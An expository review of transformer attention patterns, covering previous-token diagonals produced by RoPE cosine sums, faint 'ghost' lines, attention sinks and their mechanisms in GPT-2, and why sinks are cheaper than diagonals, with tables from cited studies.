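The idea is older than today's language models. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) trained models to translate English into Russian, German and French, and studied the 48 heads of the encoder, the part that reads the English sentence. They called a head positional if its largest weight fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. That position was always the previous or the next token. The largest weight in these heads averaged more than 0.8.

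Voita's team also traced predictions back through the network to see which heads contributed most, and the positional heads mostly ranked near the top. They then trained the English–Russian model further with a penalty for every head it kept. Removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, by only 0.15. Positional heads were among the last removed, along with heads that followed grammatical links. Voita and colleagues never held that distance explains every head, and they reported that one head in the English–Russian model found a verb's object 78% of the time, against 41% for a baseline based on distance.

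Since so many encoder heads learn to attend to neighbours, one could set those patterns by hand instead of learning them. In *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020) did this for seven of the eight heads in every encoder layer. One head attends to the token itself, one to the previous token and one to the next. Two more spread their weight over the rest of the left and right context, and the last two give more weight to the start and the end of the sentence. None of the seven patterns depends on what the words are. The table gives BLEU scores for models with six encoder and six decoder layers.

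| Task (training sentences) | Eight learned heads | Seven fixed, one learned | One learned head only |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German (2.9 million) | 25.02 | 24.63 | 23.87 |
| German to English (2.9 million) | 30.99 | 30.61 | 30.17 |
| German to English (159,000) | 30.86 | 32.95 | 30.22 |
| English to Vietnamese (133,000) | 29.85 | 31.05 | 28.67 |
| Vietnamese to English (133,000) | 26.15 | 29.16 | 25.03 |
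| Korean to English (90,000) | 6.67 | 8.43 | 6.14 |

With 2.9 million sentences, the fixed patterns lowered the score by about 0.4 points. With small training sets they raised it by one to three points, presumably because the model no longer had to learn from little data that neighbours are useful. The fixed heads do contribute, since dropping them and keeping only the learned head lowered the score by between 0.4 and 4.1 points (last column).

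This doesn't prove that the learned heads had encoded only distance. The model kept one learned head per layer and a fully learned decoder, and either may have done work that the other heads used to do. Raganato and colleagues also warn that purely local heads can make a model worse at choosing the right sense of an ambiguous word, so the learned head has to compensate.

### Lines that survive random text

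Cheng and colleagues, who reported the slashes in Qwen2.5-7B, tested more directly what a learned line depends on. They first needed a measure of how strong a line is. Their average slash score at offset Δ is the mean weight that tokens place on the token Δ places back, averaged over prompts:

$$\text{score}(\Delta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N-\Delta}\sum_{i=\Delta+1}^{N}A_{i,\,i-\Delta}\right]$$

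N is the number of tokens in the prompt. The previous-token matrix for "The dog chased a cat" scores 0.875 at offset 1. Cheng's team computed the score for every head in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used 500 prompts from a long-document benchmark, each cut to 6,000 tokens, and left out the first four positions, where sinks would distort the average. A head counts as slash-dominant at an offset if its score there is at least 0.1.

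That criterion is looser than the definition in *WavePrune*, and different kinds of head meet it. A score of 0.1 can mean that every token puts a tenth of its weight on the line, or that one token in ten puts all of its weight there. The second kind of head could well follow some grammatical link. A passing score also doesn't always mean a single sharp line. In Gemma-7B, Cheng's team list 39 heads at offset 1, six at offset 2, two at offset 3 and one at offset 4, and the same head in the first layer appears in all four lists. Its heatmap must have a band beside the diagonal that fades with distance.

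The score alone can't distinguish distance from structure, so they repeated the measurement on 500 new prompts of 6,000 tokens. They drew each token at random from the model's whole vocabulary, which has about 150,000 entries for Qwen2.5. These prompts have no grammar or topic, so a line that depended on relations between words should disappear.

Most lines kept more than half of their strength, and many grew stronger:

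| Head | Offset | Score on documents | Score on random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, layer 0, head 7 | 1 | 0.904 | 0.999 |
| Gemma-7B, layer 13, head 3 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.752 |
| Llama3-8B, layer 1, head 20 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.749 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 13, head 13 | 1 | 0.664 | 0.904 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 0, head 5 | 2 | 0.192 | 0.100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 6, head 15 | 4 | 0.114 | 0.049 |

A line probably gets brighter on random text because each row of attention weights must sum to one, and real text contains more tokens whose content draws weight away from the line. If so, the two heads that score 0.333 on documents attend to the previous token by default but still respond to content. The lines in the last two rows of the table, at offsets 2 and 4, lost about 48% and 57% of their strength on random text, so distance explains them less well.

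Cheng and colleagues conclude that slash-dominance is "intrinsic to the model architecture". This claim is somewhat stronger than their test supports, because they tested only trained models. Training sets the query and key weights, so a model with the same architecture but different weights might have its lines elsewhere or have none. The test does show that the strong lines at offset 1 appear even without meaningful text.

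### How a sum of cosines makes a line

A head can attend by distance only if the differences between tokens have little effect on its attention scores. Cheng's team found that in slash-dominant heads, the queries, and often the keys, are nearly the same across tokens before RoPE rotates them.

To see why this produces a line, take one query and one key. RoPE splits a query of 128 numbers into 64 pairs and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. At position i it turns the arrow for pair ℓ by an angle of iθ_ℓ, where θ_ℓ is the frequency of that pair, and it turns the matching arrow of a key at position j by jθ_ℓ. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. The two rotations change that angle by θ_ℓ(i − j). Adding up the pairs, and leaving out the constant scaling, gives the logit:

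$$s_{ij}=\sum_{\ell} A_\ell\cos\big(\theta_\ell\,(i-j)+\varphi_\ell\big)$$

A_ℓ is the product of the two arrows' lengths, and φ_ℓ is the angle between them before rotation. Both usually depend on the tokens at i and j. But if all tokens share one query vector and one key vector, A_ℓ and φ_ℓ are constant, so the logit depends only on the offset i − j. The bright line appears at the offset where the sum is largest.

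Take three pairs with frequencies 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and set the angles φ to −1, −0.5 and −0.25 so that all three cosines peak at offset 1. With every A equal to 1:

| Offset | Frequency 1 | Frequency 0.5 | Frequency 0.25 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 2.39 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | **3.00** |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 2.39 |
| 3 | −0.42 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 4 | −0.99 | 0.07 | 0.73 | −0.19 |
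| 5 | −0.65 | −0.42 | 0.54 | −0.53 |

With a lead of 0.61, the weight at offset 1 is less than twice the weight at offset 2, so the peak is not yet a sharp line. Longer query and key vectors sharpen it. If every A is 5, the lead grows to 3.07, and a token with five tokens before it puts 91% of its weight on the previous token and about 4% each on itself and on the token two places back.

Most of the difference in weight between offsets 1 and 2 comes from the faster pair, which has frequency 1. If that pair stops rotating, it adds the same amount at every offset, and the weight at offset 1 falls from about 21 times the weight at offset 2 to about twice. Stopping the pair with frequency 0.25 instead lowers the ratio only to 18.

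Cheng's team ran this kind of test on the real models. They sorted the RoPE frequencies into a high, a medium and a low band, stopped the rotation for a few frequencies in one band at a time, and recomputed the slash score:

| Head | Offset | Unchanged | Without some high | Without some medium | Without some low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, layer 0, head 7 | 1 | 0.904 | 0.043 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
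| Llama3-8B, layer 1, head 20 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.035 | 0.331 | 0.341 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 21, head 15 | 1 | 0.699 | 0.114 | 0.653 | 0.693 |
| Gemma-7B, layer 19, head 13 | 1 | 0.364 | 0.282 | 0.282 | 0.282 |
| Gemma-7B, layer 0, head 1 | 2 | 0.302 | 0.085 | 0.072 | 0.072 |

The first three heads behave as the cosine sum predicts. In the last two, disturbing any of the bands had almost the same effect, so the test doesn't show that these heads depend on high frequencies in particular. Overall, removing high frequencies did the most damage in all three models, and removing low frequencies did the least.

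### Why the queries and keys are alike

Cheng and colleagues measured how alike the queries are by stacking them in a table, one row per token, and computing the share of the table's total squared size that its strongest direction accounts for. This share is 1 when every row is a multiple of a single vector, which means the table has rank one. In each of the three models, the share averaged more than 0.9 over the slash-dominant heads for the queries or for the keys, and it was lower over all heads. The lengths of the vectors varied by at most 12%.

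However, this often holds for only the queries or only the keys. In head 15 of Qwen's layer 21, the share is 0.963 for the queries and 0.712 for the keys. A key that differs from the others can raise or lower the logits in its whole column, so the content of the attended token can still affect the weights. This may be one reason scores changed as much as they did between documents and random tokens.

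The vectors that enter that head are far from alike, since their strongest direction accounts for only 0.235 of the total. The weight matrices that produce queries and keys aren't close to rank one either. The likeness has to come from how the vectors and matrices interact, and Cheng's team could trace this in the first layer, where the incoming vectors are the embeddings of the vocabulary.

In Gemma and Llama, the embeddings lie roughly on a cone, all at a similar angle to one central axis. Each embedding is therefore the sum of a shared part along the axis and a part that differs between tokens. A head that mostly amplifies the shared part gives every token nearly the same query. Along the directions that dominate these heads' queries and keys, the strength of the embeddings varied by 4% to 8% of its average in Gemma and by 8% to 34% in Llama. Along a random direction, it varied by around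 ten times its average.

Qwen2.5 produces the same result differently, by adding a fixed vector, called a bias, to every query and key. In one first-layer head, the bias has a length of 467, while the part of the key that depends on the token has an average length of about 7, so the token changes the key very little.

For later layers, where each vector already contains information from other positions, Cheng's team measured the similarity but did not explain it. They did test whether the models need the extra variety, by replacing some query and key matrices with simpler ones that keep only the strongest directions. In Qwen, this removed 6.5% of the query and key parameters, and the average score on a set of long-document tasks went from 37.80 to 37.84. In Llama, it removed 5.9%, and the score fell from 38.60 to 38.00.

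### What the training theorem assumes and proves

These measurements describe finished models. Cheng and colleagues analysed a small transformer on an artificial task to show that training can produce such a head. Each prompt is a list of worked examples, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, followed by a question x. Every y is the dot product of its x with a hidden vector that changes from prompt to prompt. The easiest way to answer is to find an earlier x equal to the question and copy its y. Since x and y are separate tokens, the model must first copy each x into the position of the y that follows it.

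The proof rests on some strong assumptions:

- Every token's embedding contains the same fixed vector, at right angles to the part that holds its content. This is an exact version of the cone.
- The frequencies that rotate the fixed vector add up to a pulse. The sum of cos(θx) over these frequencies is high at x = 0 and nearly flat for every other whole number up to the length of the prompt.
- The first layer computes its queries and keys from the fixed vector only, so it can't respond to content at all.
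- Most of the other weights stay fixed, and training adjusts the first layer before the second.

Under these conditions, gradient descent produces a line at offset 1 in the first layer. Each token's attention weight on the previous token is at least 1 − ε, where ε shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N as the prompt length N grows. The second layer then learns to attend to the examples whose x matches the question, and the error becomes small. The solution also works for hidden vectors absent from training.

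Cheng's team compared the pulse assumption with the real models. They added up the cosines of the frequencies that contribute most to the logits in slash-dominant heads and found a similar spike at zero.

The theorem shows that a shared component plus RoPE is enough to produce a diagonal line. It can't show whether training prefers distance to content, because the first layer has no access to content. RoPE also isn't necessary for a line, since GPT-2 and BERT have previous-token heads with absolute position embeddings.

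The head learned offset 1 from the way its training data are laid out. Cheng and colleagues point out that if each y stood Δ places after its x, the same argument would give a line at offset Δ. Nichani's team found much the same with their hidden graphs, where a purely positional head stored a real structure. "Distance alone" describes how such a head selects its target in a given text, but it does not explain why the head learned that distance.

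### Faint lines far from the diagonal

In addition to the lines at offsets 0 to 4 discussed so far, Cheng's team report lines at offsets from 500 to 5,000 in Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but not in Gemma-7B. These lines are about a hundred times fainter, and the threshold for them is 0.001 instead of 0.1. The team skipped the offsets in between because relations between nearby words affect the scores there too much.

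A score of 0.001 is only about two to five times what uniform attention would give at offsets between 500 and 4,000. If every token in a 6,000-token prompt spread its weight evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, the score would be about 0.00045 at offset 500 and 0.0002 at offset 4,000. The strongest long line that Cheng's team list, at offset 2,294 in layer 6 of Qwen, scores 0.0075 on documents and 0.0232 on random tokens. The line is clearly real, but it accounts for a small part of the head's attention. The same head is slash-dominant at offset 1 as well.

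The cosine sum could explain that pairing. Every cosine repeats, so at some larger offset they all come close to their peaks together again. In the example with frequencies 1, 0.5 and 0.25, this happens at offset 26, where the sum is 2.99, almost the same as the 3.00 at offset 1. With every A at 5, a token with 27 tokens before it puts 46% of its weight on the previous token, down from 91%, and 44% on the token 26 places back. Real models have many more frequencies, most of them much slower, so the repeats come later and are usually weaker.

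*WavePrune* calls these repeats "ghost" sub-diagonals and proves that they are unavoidable if all queries are identical and all keys are identical. For any frequencies and any positive tolerance, infinitely many offsets have a logit within that tolerance of the highest. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Cheng's team, because their pulse has to stay flat only up to the length of the prompt.

The two papers mostly agree on where the faint lines come from. *WavePrune* also tests whether the lines are useful to a model by cutting off each frequency after its first full turn, so that a pair with frequency θ contributes to the logit only for offsets up to 2π/θ. In a Qwen3-8B head with a strong line at offset 1, the faint lines disappeared. Without any retraining, the average score on a benchmark of long-document tasks rose from 35.7 to 40.0 in that model, and by 0.5 to 1.2 points in three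 others. In Qwen3-8B, the score peaked with a cut-off near one full turn and fell with later cut-offs.

In Llama3.1-8B, however, the score dropped from 38.2 to 35.2. That model seems to benefit from something beyond the first turn, but the cause is still unclear. The cut-off also removes everything else that fast frequencies contribute at long range, including noise in heads that search for content. The higher scores are therefore good evidence that models can do without the repeats, but weaker evidence that the ghost lines themselves did harm. Either way, a faint line at offset 937 is probably an artefact of RoPE, not a sign that something in the text recurs every 937 tokens.

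### Queries that change slowly

The account so far holds only if queries are nearly the same across the whole prompt. Yang and colleagues start from the weaker condition that each query resembles the one just before it. They measure this self-similarity as the cosine between successive queries, which averaged about 0.80 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.86 in Qwen2.5-7B.

Suppose neighbouring keys are similar too. Moving one row down and one column to the right in the attention matrix leaves the offset unchanged, and with it the RoPE rotation R. The logit changes only because the query and the key do:

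$$s_{i+1,\,j+1}-s_{ij}=(q_{i+1}-q_i)^{\top}R\,k_{j+1}+q_i^{\top}R\,(k_{j+1}-k_j)$$

If neighbouring queries differ by at most ε, and neighbouring keys do too, then moving one step along a diagonal changes the logit by at most ε times the sum of the largest query norm and the largest key norm. When ε is small, logits therefore vary slowly along every diagonal, and any pattern tends to run parallel to the diagonals.

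The same reasoning applies to vertical stripes. Moving down a column keeps the key, changes the query a little, and increases the offset by one. If a slow frequency dominates the logit, one more step of rotation barely changes it, so a token with a high logit in one row also has a high logit in the next. In a head with a clear stripe, Yang's team found that a single slow pair supplied about 51% of the total weight of all pairs. When successive queries differ a lot, neither argument holds, and attention jumps around the text.

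This elegantly brings several shapes under one rule, but the bound holds equally for every diagonal, bright or dark, and would hold even if all the logits in the matrix were the same. Self-similarity explains why a pattern runs parallel to the diagonal, but we need something like the cosine sum to explain why offset 1 is bright and offset 3 is not.

Yang's group do use one term of that sum to predict the spacing of parallel lines. If one pair with frequency θ dominates the keys, the lines should be 2π/θ tokens apart. They tested this on a Qwen2.5 head that has a single diagonal and whose dominant pair takes more than two million tokens to turn once. When they moved the large key components to faster pairs, 2 and 5, several parallel lines appeared. By the formula, the spacing should be about 10 tokens for pair 2 and 18 for pair 5. Changing the RoPE setting that controls all the frequencies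 also changed the spacing in the predicted direction.

The head with the slow pair is hard to reconcile with the claim that fast frequencies make the diagonals, and Yang's team dispute that fast frequencies are the only cause. But a pair that takes two million tokens to complete one rotation can't by itself produce noticeably different scores for offsets 1 and 2. Either smaller, faster pairs sharpen the line in that head, or part of the line comes from the tokens' content, since neighbouring tokens tend to have similar vectors.

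An ablation gives some support to the second possibility. Yang and colleagues switched off RoPE in a head with a clean diagonal, where successive queries had a similarity of 0.99. The diagonal became rough and broken, with vertical streaks across it, but did not vanish. When they kept RoPE and shuffled some of the queries in time, the similarity fell to 0.97 and the diagonal remained, overlaid with scattered bright dots. This evidence comes from one head, judged by eye, but RoPE's distances alone do not easily explain a diagonal that partly survives without RoPE.

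Their account also allows for lines whose spacing comes from the input. If a text repeats every L tokens, as data records or similar lines of code may, its queries, keys and attention pattern repeat too. RoPE strengthens the repetition when the dominant pair makes close to a whole number of turns in L tokens. Random tokens would remove the repetition from the input, so the test Cheng's team used should separate these lines from purely positional ones.

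### What a positional head passes on

The main objection to the view that diagonal lines record distance alone is that a head can choose its source by distance and still carry that source's content. For example, a head with a perfect line at offset 1 produces the same heatmap for "The dog chased a cat" and "The cat chased a dog", but "chased" receives the value of "dog" in the first sentence and the value of "cat" in the second.

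The fixed heads of Raganato and colleagues are the clearest example of this, because their weights can't contain any information about the sentence. They trained models with the fixed patterns, then switched off one head type at a time. In the models with six encoder and six decoder layers, switching off the previous-word head lowered the score by 3.05 BLEU from English to German and 3.26 in the other direction. With only one decoder layer, the losses were 5.72 and 5.21. Switching off the one learned head lowered the score less in all four cases, for example by 0.58 and 0.78 in the larger models. Switching off the head that attends to the current word changed the score by at most 0.15, perhaps because the residual connection already carries each token's own vector forward.

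The same thing would explain why BERT's question answering collapsed when Guan's team removed its diagonal heads. Cheng and colleagues likewise describe their own diagonal lines as passing the meaning of earlier tokens to later ones. In their theorem, the second layer can find the right example only because the first layer has passed each x to its y. An induction head gets its information the same way.

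One result seems to suggest the opposite. When Yang's group removed whole layers from language models, they got better results if they favored removing layers with high query self-similarity. With 28% of Llama-3.1-8B removed, average accuracy on four tests was 59.1%, compared with 53.5% for the standard criterion. This suggests that models depend less on layers with predictable patterns. But high self-similarity occurs with stripes as well as diagonals, and a whole layer includes much besides attention, so the result provides little evidence about previous-token heads in particular.

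## The view that sinks and self-attention switch a head off

Many researchers think a vertical stripe marks a head that passes on almost nothing, unlike a positional head with a line at offset 1, which still passes on content. For example, if a head links objects to their verbs, the row for "the" has no good match, but its weights must still sum to one. On this view, the weight goes to a token whose value vector is close to zero, so the head adds almost nothing to the vector of "the".

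In a row with 1,000 available tokens and no match, if every logit is 0, each token gets a weight of 0.001. The head then outputs the average of 1,000 values, which is blurred but not zero. If the first token instead has a logit of 10 and a value of zero, it gets 96% of the weight, and the other values contribute 4% as much as before. If one of the other tokens does match, with a logit of 14, it gets 98% of the weight and the head works normally. The first token's logit therefore acts as a threshold that a match has to exceed.

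### From separators to the first token

Clark and colleagues proposed that attention to the separator token switches a head off in BERT, whose input has a separator after each of two passages of text. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the separators. If attention had been spread evenly over the 128 tokens, the two separators would have received about 1/64 of it.

The separators put more than 90% of their attention on themselves and each other. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that they collect a summary of each passage for other heads to use, because they would have to attend broadly over the passage to do that. The head that matches direct objects with their verbs also fits the first explanation better, because words other than nouns mostly attended to a separator in that head.

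Clark's team then computed how much a small change in each attention weight would change BERT's prediction error. For weights on the separators, this effect became very small from layer 5 onwards, the same layer where attention to them became high. They called the pattern a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. The test covers only small changes, so it doesn't show that BERT would still work without the separators.

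Removing a sink entirely can badly damage a model's predictions. Xiao and colleagues, who introduced the term "attention sink" in 2023, wanted to run language models on very long streams of text by keeping only the most recent tokens in memory. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) recounts that predictions became drastically worse once the first few tokens dropped out of memory, and that keeping four of them fixed the problem. This is expected if the first tokens are a harmless place for heads to put unneeded attention weight. Without them, that weight would fall on tokens with real content, and heads that should add nothing would add noise.

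Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted how many heads behave this way. In their measure, a head has a sink if the first token gets more than 0.3 of the weight on average. The table gives the percentage of heads that qualify, for texts of 64 tokens:

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0 | 70.3 | 62.3 |
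| Mistral-7B | 97.5 | 75.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama2-7B | 92.5 | 90.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 99.0 | 91.2 | 0.0 |

Most sinks survive random text, as the strong lines at offset 1 did, so they don't depend on meaning either. The last column looks different because, as Gu's team proved, a run of identical tokens produces identical vectors at every position in models with RoPE. Every token then looks like the first one, and attention spreads over all of them. GPT-2 adds a different position embedding to each token, which probably explains why its first token still stands out.

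To see when sinks emerge, Gu and colleagues trained small models with about 60 million parameters for 20,000 steps. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and then became more common. With too little training data, they didn't appear. When the team randomised the first two tokens of every training text, the sink moved to the second token, which shows that a sink doesn't have to form at the first position.

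Their most informative experiment gave each head an extra key, learned in training, with a value fixed at zero, so the model could put weight on something that was not a token and contributed nothing. About 73% of heads had a sink on the extra key and none had one on the first token, while the prediction error was practically the same (3.72, compared with 3.73). When the team replaced the zero value with a fixed vector of length 20, only 1.5% of heads still had a sink on the extra key, and 26% had one on the first token. Heads evidently need somewhere to put their weight without disturbing the output.

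### How GPT-2 builds its sink

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the parts of the smallest GPT-2 model that produce the stripe. GPT-2 adds a learned constant vector, the query bias b, to every query. Leaving out the scaling and the key bias, the logit splits into two terms:

$$s_{ij}=\tilde q_i\cdot k_j+b\cdot k_j$$

Here q̃ is the part of the query that depends on the attending token. The second term doesn't contain i, so it raises or lowers a whole column by the same amount. A key that points in the same direction as b therefore produces a vertical stripe. The biases in Qwen2.5 help produce diagonals by making all the keys nearly equal, but GPT-2's stripe requires one key to differ from the rest.

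The first token's key differs because of its position. Each layer of a transformer also contains a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. In GPT-2's first layer, this network turns the first position's embedding into a vector with three extremely large components. The key matrices of later layers convert these components into a key that lines up with b.

Ran-Milo's team tested each step by changing the model while it processed 300 texts, each cut to 40 tokens. They measured the average attention weight on the first token in layers 4 to 11, counting only attention from the second half of each text because early tokens have few others to attend to.

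| Change to the model | Weight on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Erase the first token's word embedding | 0.561 |
| Give the first token the position embedding of place 2 | 0.017 |
| Swap the processed position signals of places 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Make the same swap with the raw position embeddings | 0.557 |
| Remove all position embeddings | 0.099 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 |
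| Skip all feed-forward networks | 0.283 |
| Erase the key weights for the three large components | 0.367 |
| Erase the key weights for three random components | 0.563 |

The processed position signal is decisive for the sink, and which word comes first makes almost no difference. Without the query bias, 45% of the sink remains, and Ran-Milo's team have not identified what else contributes.

None of these parts is necessary for sinks, since other researchers have found sinks in models without a query bias, without feed-forward networks or without position embeddings. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that training produces a sink from whatever parts are available. Their circuit explains how GPT-2 forms a sink, but they do not claim to explain why a sink is useful.

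### Protection against over-mixing

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that sinks keep deep models from mixing their tokens too much. Attention averages vectors, and repeated averaging makes them more alike. If each layer halved the differences between tokens, only about a thousandth of those differences would remain after ten layers, and the largest Llama 3.1 model has 126 layers.

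They measure mixing by how much a small change to token i at the input can alter token j after L layers, and they prove an upper bound:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\|\;\le\; C^{L}\sum_{\text{routes } i\to j}\bar\alpha^{(L)}\cdots\bar\alpha^{(1)}$$

A route is a chain of tokens, one per layer, through which token i can influence token j. Each ᾱ is the attention weight on one step of the route, summed over the heads, plus a constant when the route stays at the same token. C limits how much any layer can amplify a change. When heads put most of their weight on the first token, the factors are smaller on every route between other tokens. The bound treats the attention weights as fixed, although in a real model changing one token also changes the weights.

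Barbero and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 7B by changing one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracking how far the effect spread. Like most current models, Gemma reads a special start token before the text, and this token is its sink. The change had little effect on the other tokens when the start token was present, but it spread much further without the start token, and the attention matrices became smoother.

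Another of their experiments reveals a weakness in this comparison. They trained small models that always had a start token in the first position and then removed it. The sinks vanished, but the prediction error also rose from 2.69 to 7.56, so the models had practically stopped working. If Gemma reacts similarly, the extra spread may partly reflect a broken model and not just the loss of a protective sink.

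Their other experiments avoid this problem because they leave the models intact. If sinks limit mixing, they should be more common in models trained on longer texts, where there is more to mix. Barbero's team trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the length of the training texts. Sinks were nearly absent at 128 tokens and much more common at longer lengths, while prediction error stayed similar. Larger models should also have more sinks. In Llama 3.1, the share of heads that put at least 0.8 of their weight on the start token was 46% in the 8B model, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model.

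Both trends fit the over-mixing account, but the simpler no-op account could also predict them. In a longer text, a specialised head has more irrelevant tokens to avoid, and a larger model may have more specialised heads. For example, one head in Gemma's first layer attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. The apostrophe has the largest value vector and the start token the smallest, so the head makes a large update after an apostrophe and almost none elsewhere. Barbero's group compare this to an if-else statement.

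The two accounts are compatible, since one describes a single head and the other the combined effect of many. But over-mixing can't explain why models use the first token for this purpose, because a head with a bright main diagonal instead of a stripe doesn't mix tokens either.

### Hard and soft switches

Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) compare the two patterns in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*. They define a hard switch as a head whose output is zero for some tokens. A soft switch outputs either zero or the token's own content for those tokens, so it moves no information between them but may still update each one.

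They first checked whether dense attention really makes tokens more alike. In principle it might not, because the matrices that produce a head's output could push the tokens apart again. But in Llama3-8B, replacing the real attention weights with equal ones made the token vectors clearly more similar, and they found the same in other models. Switching a head off, through either a sink or self-attention, would prevent this mixing.

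Their main result about hard switches is that, under certain conditions, only a sink can produce an output of exactly zero. Some tokens in their setting are dormant, meaning that the head should output zero for them. For the others, the head should copy an earlier token. The start token, numbered 0, has a value of zero. If W is the matrix that turns a token's vector x into its contribution to the output, a dormant token i needs

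$$\sum_{j\ge 1}A_{ij}\,Wx_j=0$$

A sink achieves this by making every weight in the sum zero. There are two other possibilities. The contributions of several tokens could cancel out, or the token could attend to itself and have a contribution of zero. Súkeník and colleagues rule these out with two conditions:

- The head's outputs span as many dimensions as its inputs. W then can't erase any token's content, because a later token may need to copy it.
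- The token vectors in each text are linearly independent, or they all lie strictly on one side of some plane through the origin.

By the first condition, the contributions can cancel only if the weighted sum of the x_j is zero. Suppose that all the vectors lie on one side of a plane through the origin, and let u be the plane's normal pointing to that side, so that each u·x_j is positive. No attention weight is negative, so the sum of A_ij(u·x_j) can be zero only if every weight in it is zero. All of the token's attention must therefore go to the start token. The same is true if the vectors are linearly independent.

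The second condition seems to hold in practice. Across 50 texts from four datasets, the vectors of all other tokens pointed away from the start token's vector in the middle layers of GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 7B. The direction opposite to the start token's vector can therefore serve as u. This arrangement also makes it easy for a head to form a sink, because one key can stand out from all the others.

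The proof requires exact zeros, which softmax never produces. It also assumes that the start token's value is exactly zero and that the model is optimal for the task. The theorem doesn't cover a real head that outputs a little noise for its dormant tokens, so it supports sinks as the natural way to switch a head off but doesn't rule out approximate alternatives.

A main diagonal can't be a hard switch under these conditions, but it can be a soft one. If a token attends only to itself, the head adds Wx_i to its vector, much as a feed-forward network updates each token separately. Súkeník's team counted the heads with at least 40% of their attention on the main diagonal:

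| Model | Share of heads |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 9.5% |

Llama 3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so its share is about six. Those six are still more than a tenth of the heads without a sink, because nearly all of the model's heads have one by the same 40% threshold. A head can meet that threshold and still take more than half of its input from other tokens, so the count measures how common bright main diagonals are, not how many heads are fully off.

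Raganato's translation models did almost as well without the fixed head that attends to the current word, which is some evidence that self-attention adds little.

### What a stripe and a diagonal cost

Stripes are much more common than diagonals, even if both patterns stop tokens from mixing. Súkeník and colleagues suggest that this is because stripes need smaller weights. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so it tends to favour the solution with smaller weights when two work equally well.

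They start with a simple case of n tokens whose vectors are all at right angles and have length 1. A matrix M then contains the logits directly, with one row for each attending token. For a sink, every row needs a high logit κ in the first column and zeros elsewhere. For a diagonal, each row needs κ in its own column:

$$M_{\text{sink}}=\begin{pmatrix}\kappa&0&\cdots&0\\ \kappa&0&\cdots&0\\ \vdots&\vdots&&\vdots\\ \kappa&0&\cdots&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_{\text{diag}}=\begin{pmatrix}\kappa&0&\cdots&0\\ 0&\kappa&\cdots&0\\ \vdots&\vdots&\ddots&\vdots\\ 0&0&\cdots&\kappa\end{pmatrix}$$

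A head builds M from its query and key matrices. The smallest weight penalty needed to produce a given M is proportional to M's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. This norm is κ√n for the sink matrix, which has one nonzero singular value, and κn for the diagonal matrix, which has n singular values of κ.

With 1,024 tokens, let κ be the score each query gives its chosen token, and let all other scores be zero. The nuclear norm of the score matrix (the sum of its singular values) is then 32κ for a sink, which is κ times the square root of 1,024, and 1,024κ for a diagonal. Putting 90% of each token's attention on its chosen token takes a κ of about 9.1, which gives norms of about 292 and 9,350. The diagonal's norm is 32 times as large because each token needs a query that matches its own key and no other, while in a sink all tokens can share one query that matches one key.

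Unlike a real model, the simple case gives every token its own dimension. If position plays no part, a head with 128 components per key can produce a logit matrix with at most 128 independent directions, so it can't build the diagonal matrix for 1,024 tokens. Real diagonals must therefore use a method that needs fewer dimensions, and RoPE may provide one. In Cheng's cosine sum, identical queries and identical keys are enough to produce a line at a fixed offset, which can be 0. The head then wouldn't have to tell the tokens apart by content. Súkeník's team sketch how their analysis might extend to RoPE but leave a full comparison of the requirements to future work. Position encoding alone can't explain the shares in the table above, though, since Gemma and Llama both use RoPE and their shares differ by a factor of about 16.

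The simple case also leaves out the update that a diagonal head makes to the tokens it switches off. If that update is useful, a model with a sink has to produce it elsewhere, in the feed-forward network. Súkeník and colleagues therefore analysed a complete one-head layer in which dormant tokens should double their vectors and the others should receive the vector of the token before them. The doubling favours the diagonal, because a diagonal head gives each dormant token its own vector, which is exactly what must be added to double it.

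The sink still has the lower cost in long texts. With suitable position vectors, its cost grows only with the logarithm of the text length, while the diagonal's grows in proportion to the length. In such layers trained by the team, doubling the length beyond 100 tokens raised the sink's cost by about 6% and nearly doubled the diagonal's. A second theorem covers tokens that come in groups with similar vectors, such as the pieces of one word. The more similar the vectors in a group are, the higher the cost for each token to attend to itself and not to its neighbours. The diagonal might still have the lower cost in some cases, but the team have not proved where.

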